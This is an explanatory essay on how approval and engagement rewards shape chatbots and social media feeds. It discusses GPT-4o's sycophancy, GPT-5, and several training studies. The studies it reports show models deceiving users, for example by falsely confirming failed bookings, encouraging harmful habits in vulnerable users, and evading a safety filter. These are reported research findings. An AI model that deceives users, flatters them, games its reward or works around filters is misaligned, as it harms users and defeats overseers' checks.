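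HH could not have caused most of these crises, because it was in general use for only about four days. In March, before HH was released, Altman had already received puzzling emails from users about extraordinary conversations. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. It could see the flattery in screenshots on social media, but had no comparable way to see a delusion developing over several weeks.

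It is still unclear how often ChatGPT caused such crises. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't show how many would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. Some doctors think that a system that tends to tell people what they want to hear can trigger or worsen delusions in vulnerable users. OpenAI and others say the system's causal role is unresolved, according to Schechner and colleagues.

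### OpenAI's defence of return visits

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it valued finished tasks over time spent in ChatGPT and treated return visits as a sign of usefulness. It argued that people would keep subscribing if ChatGPT helped them. The company added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measurement of long-term usefulness, though it didn't explain how.

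The business argument is somewhat persuasive, because a subscriber who finishes a task in five minutes pays as much as one who stays for an hour and costs less to serve. OpenAI's incentives therefore differ from those of a company that earns money from every extra minute.

Yet return visits can be a poor guide to how useful a model is, as HH suggests. If the four employees are right, HH brought users back more often than the other candidates did, but OpenAI soon decided that releasing it had been a mistake. Some of those visits may have reflected real improvements in memory or problem-solving, and a short test can't show whether users had formed a lasting habit or were only curious about something new. But a company choosing models by daily returns would still have picked HH, which OpenAI later had to withdraw.

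Daily use remained important to OpenAI, whose "Code Orange" in October set a goal of 5% more daily users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote in his message that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced, and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI had also used the label "Code Orange" that spring for its response to the sycophancy crisis, according to Schechner and colleagues.

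The October memo is good evidence of commercial pressure, but weaker evidence about training. A company can attract more daily users with faster answers or new features, and the accounts of the memo don't show that anyone turned its growth target into a reward signal. Altman's "code red" in December is more direct evidence, since it called for better use of user signals. Schechner and colleagues report that by then he believed OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of training on feedback. The company told them it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

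### GPT-5 and the demand for warmth

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after training it to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This resembles the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived, but OpenAI did not publish the size of its penalty.

On fixed prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt of the GPT-4o version it kept after the rollback, but noted that system prompts affect a model less than further training does.

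These results suggest that an immediate reward can discourage flattery as well as encourage it. They don't isolate the effect of the sycophancy score, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. They may also overstate the improvement if OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing. However, outside evidence also suggests that GPT-5 improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still failed to recognise harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

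Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, but its launch provoked a backlash from many users, partly because OpenAI had immediately removed GPT-4o. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Dataconomy (2025) reported that on 15 August OpenAI announced it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

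Some users in the backlash wanted GPT-4o's manner even after they had read about its risks and tried an alternative, which complicates the idea that OpenAI imposed a flattering product on people for its own benefit. One man credited the model with talking him out of suicide, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. A model can also be warm without being sycophantic, for example by delivering an unwelcome correction kindly. If a company removes warmth and sycophancy at the same time, it learns little about which one its users miss.

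OpenAI has kept adjusting how ChatGPT responds. In October 2025 it trained GPT-5 to respond better to distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. Its release notes describe a more conversational default personality in January 2026 and a more measured tone in February. In March OpenAI reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to keep talking, but it did not explain where the model had learned them.

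### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had better personalities and controls for warmth, which it had developed in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users (OpenAI, 2026).

The low share is a poor measure of how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because only paying subscribers could use it and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. According to To Vima, people briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was that officials had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move users to safer alternatives.

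Users protested again, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. A Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the movement to keep GPT-4o (The Decoder, *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*). Some users tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's developer service, which still offered the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

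Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026, so more evidence about the model's training may emerge. The most useful records would show how much weight OpenAI gave thumbs ratings in the April update and how versions trained without them behaved.

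## Do experiments show that the training signal causes the behaviour?

Researchers outside OpenAI can't retrain GPT-4o without its thumbs reward, but they can run that kind of comparison on smaller, openly available models.

These experiments show that a reward for approval can lead a model to deceive people within a few rounds of training. They show less clearly how much of the sycophancy in ordinary chatbots comes from such rewards, because models acquire some of it before anyone rates their answers.

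### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users. The model had already been through safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10 as that user would. After each round, the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on those labels. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

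The experiments used four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a harmful habit and wanted encouragement to continue it. In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions. In the booking setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight or a hotel, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. In the advice setting, users wondered whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling.

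Before this training, the model rarely did anything harmful, although it already tended to agree with users' politics. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted approval for a plan to steal medicine from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever, described it as "borrowing against your future winnings", and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

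In the booking setting, the model began telling users that failed bookings had gone through. At other times it kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. A false confirmation earns a good rating during the chat, and the traveller discovers the problem later, perhaps at the airport. Because the reward covered only two turns of conversation, the later discovery could not lower it.

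In the advice setting, the training signal included one later consequence of the model's advice. After hearing the advice, the simulated user decided whether to take the risk. Users who took it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. What users did next mattered to training only through their ratings, so counting this extra step gave the model a reason to steer users but no added reason to serve them better.

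Williams and colleagues accept that harmful choices don't reliably lead to good experiences in real life. They also tested horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence of what a better method would produce.

### How training singled out vulnerable users

Many people who tell a chatbot about their drinking want help to stop, and would give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged them to drink. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

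The study's cleanest evidence of cause and effect comes from a further experiment, which makes it unlikely that the profiles alone explain the behaviour. A description of a gullible person could itself invite manipulation. In this experiment, the researchers removed the descriptions and made favourite colour the only difference between the groups, and only users who liked red rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to treat the groups differently, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. People who like red aren't ordinarily described as needing to gamble more, so the difference must have come from the reward.

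In another version, the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. With such weak clues, its targeting was imperfect. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of conversations with users who didn't.

Williams and colleagues argue in a blog post about the work that the number of vulnerable users probably matters more than their share, because a model needs only enough examples to learn the pattern. A service with a billion users would have 100,000 vulnerable users even if they were only one in 10,000. Whether that would be enough depends on how often they rate answers and what else the company rewards. In the main experiments, simulated approval was the only reward.

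### Tests and filters that missed the harm

The researchers gave the trained models two standard sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. In the advice setting, measured sycophancy fell while harmful behaviour rose. The tests did not trigger the harmful behaviour because they contained none of the cues that set it off.

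Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the model was safer while it still encouraged addictions. This was the study's closest approximation to a commercial mixture of rewards, and it suggests that adding a safety signal doesn't automatically cancel the effect of rewarding approval. A safety signal that covered the same conversations as the approval reward might work better.

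The researchers tried that too, using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In the therapy setting, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, yet the model still learned to produce them. The blog post suggests that the model extrapolated from the answers that passed the filter. Among these, slightly more indulgent answers earned higher ratings, so training pushed the model further in that direction. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost everything the model wrote in this setting.

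In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter didn't flag this as deceptive, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them counted as deception.

Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. When the researchers asked a trained model to think before answering, it usually produced an argument that the harmful advice was good for the user. One prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model's reasoning included "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Training had rewarded only the model's answers, not its reasoning.

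All these results depend on simulated people, and another language model judged most of the harm. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, so the study shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes model size less of a concern, although commercial systems are still much larger.

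Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead annotators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The stakes were lower than in the therapy conversations, but annotators are also harder to exploit than users because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answers.

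### Competing for customers, voters and likes

A company may want its model to persuade an audience rather than please the user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this kind of persuasion with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

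For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions, either alone or while also training it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task.

The table gives the share of outputs that another AI judge, GPT-4o, flagged for misconduct. Misconduct means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and adding figures that weren't in the source in the other tasks. The numbers in brackets show how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its original version.

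| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 0.91% | 5.70% | 1.66% |
| Qwen, winners only | 1.43% (+0.1) | 6.97% (+2.4) | 3.97% (+5.4) |
| Qwen, winners and comments | 1.27% (+0.5) | 7.23% (+3.0) | 4.79% (+7.5) |
| Llama, original | 2.28% | 5.08% | 7.78% |
| Llama, winners only | 2.41% (+6.3) | 6.41% (+4.2) | 6.64% (+2.8) |
| Llama, winners and comments | 2.60% (+5.9) | 6.41% (+4.9) | 5.53% (+2.4) |

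The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it is by pairing figures from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with the 6.3-point sales gain had only a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The election figures come from different models. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from a Qwen run that gained 2.4 points in votes.

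The relative increases can also make the effects sound larger than they are. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's social media result is much more substantial, with the number of posts containing invented figures rising from about 17 to 49. But Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57 while its posts became more popular, so competing for likes evidently doesn't always make a model less accurate. The two models started far apart and ended fairly close together, which may mean that the audience favoured a certain style of post rather than invention itself, though two models are too few to tell.

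In the run where Qwen's sales barely changed, misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose by more than half in relative terms. This doesn't fit the idea that the model trades honesty for sales either.

The definition of disinformation is crude. A post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 counted because the article had reported at least 78, but a false claim without a number would not have. El and Zou also tracked the share of campaign statements with populist language, such as "take back", which rose from about 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to between 24% and 25% for Llama. Not everyone would call this harm, and El and Zou acknowledge that populism can express genuine public feeling.

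They then repeated the experiments with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of short biographies. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18% respectively in relative terms. Election disinformation showed no average change, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common. Invented figures on social media increased in one of the four runs and decreased in the other three. Changing the audience changed what the models learned, as it should if the training signal is driving the behaviour. The harms produced by competition for approval therefore vary with the audience.

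El and Zou checked one result with 38 human participants, who compared pairs of pitches for 49 products. One pitch in each pair came from the original Llama and the other from the version trained on winners and comments. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the model's 5.9-point gain with the simulated audience. The margin is less certain than it appears, because the statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent although 19 people judged each pair.

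This is useful evidence that simulated customers can stand in for real ones for testing which pitch appeals more, but it doesn't show that deception made the pitches appealing. The judge had flagged fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches, and participants may have just preferred the writing. They also never received the products, so they couldn't discover a false claim and rate the seller lower for it.

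### What human raters reward

Real raters may not reward flattery as readily as simulated ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) analysed 15,000 choices that people had made between pairs of answers, from a dataset Anthropic used to train its models. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, such as whether they were truthful, polite or in line with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice.

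Agreeing with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. The data therefore pushed models towards both agreement and accuracy, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. However, the bare corrections were poor answers, such as a single sentence saying that the claim didn't seem right. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of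 the time. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Sharma and colleagues then changed the reward while keeping the model the same. They instructed a model to flatter, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and selected the answer with the highest score. When they scored the answers with Claude 2's reward model, about 75% of those selected for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. With an ideal reward model that always scored truthful answers higher, the share was about 25%. Since the same model wrote the answers, the difference came from the scoring.

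Results were mixed for a model that was not instructed to flatter. Selecting answers more strongly with Claude 2's reward model made them less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or adopt the user's false beliefs. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed.

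### Were the models sycophantic before anyone rated them?

Models might agree with people because they imitate human writing or copy the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. They might also accept a wrong claim because they aren't capable enough to detect the error.

Limited ability is the less convincing explanation for sycophancy. Experiments often count only questions that a model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer, so the model's errors in those experiments can't simply come from a lack of knowledge. A 2023 study by Wei and colleagues also found that sycophancy increased with model size.

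Imitation has much stronger support. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests on each copy, measuring whether the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

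After supervised fine-tuning, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Scores on the advice test rose from 41–53% after pretraining to 75–84% after fine-tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it the same or reduced it in the other five.

A later stage of OLMo 3's training, reinforcement learning with rewards that software can verify, had a larger effect than its preference training. The share of answers agreeing with the user's opinion rose by 11.7 points during this stage. Sycophancy can apparently increase even when training doesn't reward approval, though the study doesn't explain why it did here.

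These findings make it unlikely that approval ratings are the main source of sycophancy in all chatbots. They are more consistent with the narrower prediction by Shapira and colleagues that training increases sycophancy where sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. Yang and colleagues estimated how sycophantic each training dataset was from the pattern of activity it produced inside the models. OLMo 3 was the only model whose preference data scored as more sycophantic than its fine-tuning data, and the only one whose sycophancy rose on all three tests during preference training. With only three models, this could be a coincidence. Tülu 3 also showed the largest rise on any single test, the one on opinions, although its preference data did not score higher than its fine-tuning data.

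Approval could also influence supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues note that more advanced models, which had been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. A small model that imitates their answers could inherit a habit that human ratings had encouraged. The study can't measure this, because the companies behind the advanced models don't publish their training recipes.

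Preference training in these models was also milder than in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, because it used fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers. Williams and colleagues repeatedly collected new ratings on answers from the latest version of the model. Repeated rounds create more chances for new behaviour that earns approval to appear and be reinforced. OpenAI's use of feedback from millions of live users is closer to this repeated collection.

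### Deferring to a claim and giving in to pushback

The disagreement arises partly because researchers use the word sycophancy for different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated two of these behaviours in 13 model versions from five families.

They first asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". A model's lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gives its own answer to the probability it gives B, measured without the suggestion. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

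Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and answer B a probability of 10%. Its own answer leads B by ln 8, or about 2.1, in log-odds, so a suggestion that shifts the log-odds towards B by 2.5 changes its answer. If later training changes the probabilities to 98% and 0.5%, the lead grows to about 5.3 and the same suggestion no longer changes the answer. The model now changes its answer less often, even though the suggestion shifts the log-odds just as much.

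Yao and colleagues found that later training made every model firmer, multiplying the typical lead by between about two and twenty. But even models fresh from pretraining moved towards a suggested answer, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of being wrong. Later training changed the size of these effects but largely kept their order. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which models began responding to suggested answers within the first few billion tokens, or pieces of text, of pretraining. This form of deference therefore begins long before anyone rates the model's answers.

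When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model that had been through later training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained version, even among answers held with equal certainty. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least certain about. When the user instead replied with a specific wrong answer, the trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

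Approval ratings were not necessarily responsible for the models giving in, because the effect of training depended on the recipe. In the Tülu 3 family, giving in was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every stage.

Most of these measurements came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues repeated the test that used suggestions on models with up to 72 billion parameters and found similar patterns, but their conversations lasted only two turns and the models answered with a single letter. Chatbots that reason at length before answering might respond differently.

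Later rewards may still greatly strengthen sycophancy that began early in training. Imitation explains why a model tends to agree with users, but it can't explain why the models in the colour experiment encouraged users who liked red to gamble but not users who liked blue.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

If rewards cause unwanted behaviour, developers should be able to fix the behaviour by changing the rewards. They often can, but the change may have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues demonstrated this with answer length in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Reward models tend to favour long answers, so they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using RLHF and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token the model wrote. They compared no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong one, with four training runs for each.

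The strong penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause.

The model probably stopped expressing doubt because doing so takes extra words, which the length penalty discouraged, and because reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who used only that kind of test would have seen shorter answers and no downside.

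Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing on a fixed set of answers can't reliably distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the real value of every answer in the set. This is because the set doesn't show which answers the model will write after training, which depends partly on the model's starting behaviour. A developer has to train the model, or at least select among its answers with the new reward, and then measure several behaviours in the results. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none came with enough evidence of this kind.

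A penalty on length might increase sycophancy. When eight models gave more than 14,000 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the RLHF experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

The same caution applies to the sycophancy score that OpenAI added to GPT-5's reward. A model could improve that score by disagreeing when the user is right, or by sounding more certain than it should. The booking assistant similarly kept its ratings up in another way after the filter blocked its false confirmations.

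## What does optimising for time spent and return visits do?

Unlike a thumbs-up, which records an opinion, however hasty, time spent and return visits record only what people did, and people often do things they later regret. Companies have optimised chatbots for engagement for only a few years, but they have done so for much longer with recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show someone.

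### Ranking a feed by predicted engagement

When a user opens a social media app, the software predicts how likely that user is to click on, like, comment on or keep watching each available post. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, explains that a full formula often has hundreds of further terms, including scores for the quality of a post. Twitter's formula in April 2023 used ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

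Ranking a feed this way makes people use it more. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources in their Facebook feeds also rose by 70%. That difference can't be attributed to predicted engagement alone, because the ranked feed's formula also included quality scores.

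### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research suggested was bad for well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, says the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

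Facebook began to score "meaningful social interactions", giving one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. If a ranking formula used those points as weights, a holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment would score 0.5. A provocative post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a significant comment would score 1.25 and appear above the photo, whether the comments were friendly or angry.

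Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and tests that August mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. But the company's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. They also found that publishers and political parties were changing what they wrote. The head of BuzzFeed complained that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. The company's data scientists took the complaints seriously, though publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices.

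The evidence on how the new ranking affected users is mixed. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. But Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook compared users of the new ranking with a group it had kept on the old one, the new ranking increased the number who reported the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

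These findings may be compatible, because both groups read posts from the same publishers. If publishers write angrier posts for everyone, both groups' feeds get worse, and comparing the groups does not reveal the damage. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn against treating such null results as proof that platforms have no effect.

Facebook's staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the algorithm predicted would spread through long chains of resharing. The company did this for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, wrote in an internal memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the fix more widely but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. The memo is unusually direct evidence that an executive protected an engagement metric after staff told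 him about its side effects. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to limit this. In 2021 Facebook began to expand tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts.

### Did people want what Twitter's ranking chose?

A person's Twitter feed might be angry because of the accounts they follow or because of how the platform ranks tweets. Milli and colleagues designed an audit to separate these two effects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

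The researchers measured differences in units of standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility between political camps (0.24). Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17). The ranked tweets also made participants slightly happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the negative emotions to decrease.

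Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the extra time came with little improvement in how much people wanted the tweets they saw.

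The researchers then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by people's considered preferences might therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

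The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also had a pool of only twenty tweets from which to build an alternative feed. The comparison is still stronger than earlier studies that only correlated emotional language with shares, because it accounted for whom each person followed.

### Less engagement now, more use later

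Some companies have found that a change which reduces engagement at first can increase it later. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's analysts, describes a Facebook experiment in which some users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. These users visited less at first, so a two-week test would have favoured sending more notifications. Over the year that the experiment ran, their use gradually recovered and finally rose above its expected level.

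Cunningham and colleagues describe similar reversals in the ranking of content. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. Facebook did the opposite for a random group of users by removing some quality scores from the ranking of their feeds, especially those that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

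Part of the problem is that a model that predicts taps will favour sending notifications to people who are about to open Instagram anyway, because they often tap them. Meta (2022) switched to estimating how much difference each notification would make, and sent far fewer with no decline in engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes another production experiment, which used reinforcement learning to account for later effects on users. With the best version, users received fewer notifications, opened a higher share of them and were more active each day.

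These cases matter because companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which gathers the experience of industry practitioners, says that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to show half its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, a two-week test shows about 28% of the total. Most of the practitioners agreed that, after the first few days, effects more commonly change in size than in direction. Complete reversals like Facebook's may be less common, and companies have more reason to publicise cases in which restraint benefited them.

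Measuring over a longer period therefore changed which version these companies preferred, but they were still measuring use. People can use a product more without being better off. In an experiment with more than 35,000 people, leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks slightly improved emotional well-being. Northeastern University puts the effect of leaving Facebook at about 15% of that of the average psychological intervention, and the effect of leaving Instagram at about 22%.

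### When impulses and considered preferences differ

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this could happen even if a company sincerely wanted to benefit its users. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

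In their model, a user looks at one item after another. The user's considered self remains interested after each item with probability *q*. While that interest lasts, each item is worth *v* and takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. When the interest ends, further items are worth nothing, but an impulsive self may carry on anyway, with probability *p* each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. On average, a visit produces

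items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers the part they failed to stop. With *q* at 0.8 and *W* at 1, the table compares content that only becomes more moreish with content that also becomes more valuable. In the second case, *v* rises from 2 to 2 + 2*p*.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit if *v* stays at 2 | Net benefit if *v* rises too |
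|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 | 5 |

If *v* stays at 2, raising *p* from 0 to 0.75 increases use from five items to eight and cuts the benefit from 5 to 2. If *p* reached 0.9, a visit would leave the user worse off. The considered self decides whether to visit, so a user who foresees this stays away, and the company sees a frequent user suddenly quit. If the content also becomes more valuable, use and benefit both rise at first, and the benefit falls only later. While the user keeps visiting, a company that counts only the items viewed can't tell whether the benefit is rising or falling.

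In this model, return visits are better evidence of benefit than session length, because people come back only if they expect to gain something. But return visits don't measure how large the benefit is, since a user who gains 2 from each visit returns just as one who gains 5 does. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out how past use can create a craving for more. If the model included such habits, return visits would be weaker evidence of benefit, which is a problem for OpenAI's defence of return rates.

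The model implies that a company needs other information, such as what users say they value, before it can interpret an increase in use. It can't measure how moreish any real product is.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai is an app on which people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that made engagement on the app an explicit reward. The researchers started with a 6-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on novels, which is very weak by today's standards. They then trained a separate reward model on the app's conversations to predict whether the user would keep talking. In one version, a reply counted as a success only if the user sent at least two more messages, so a reply that settled someone's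 worries and let them go to sleep counted as a failure.

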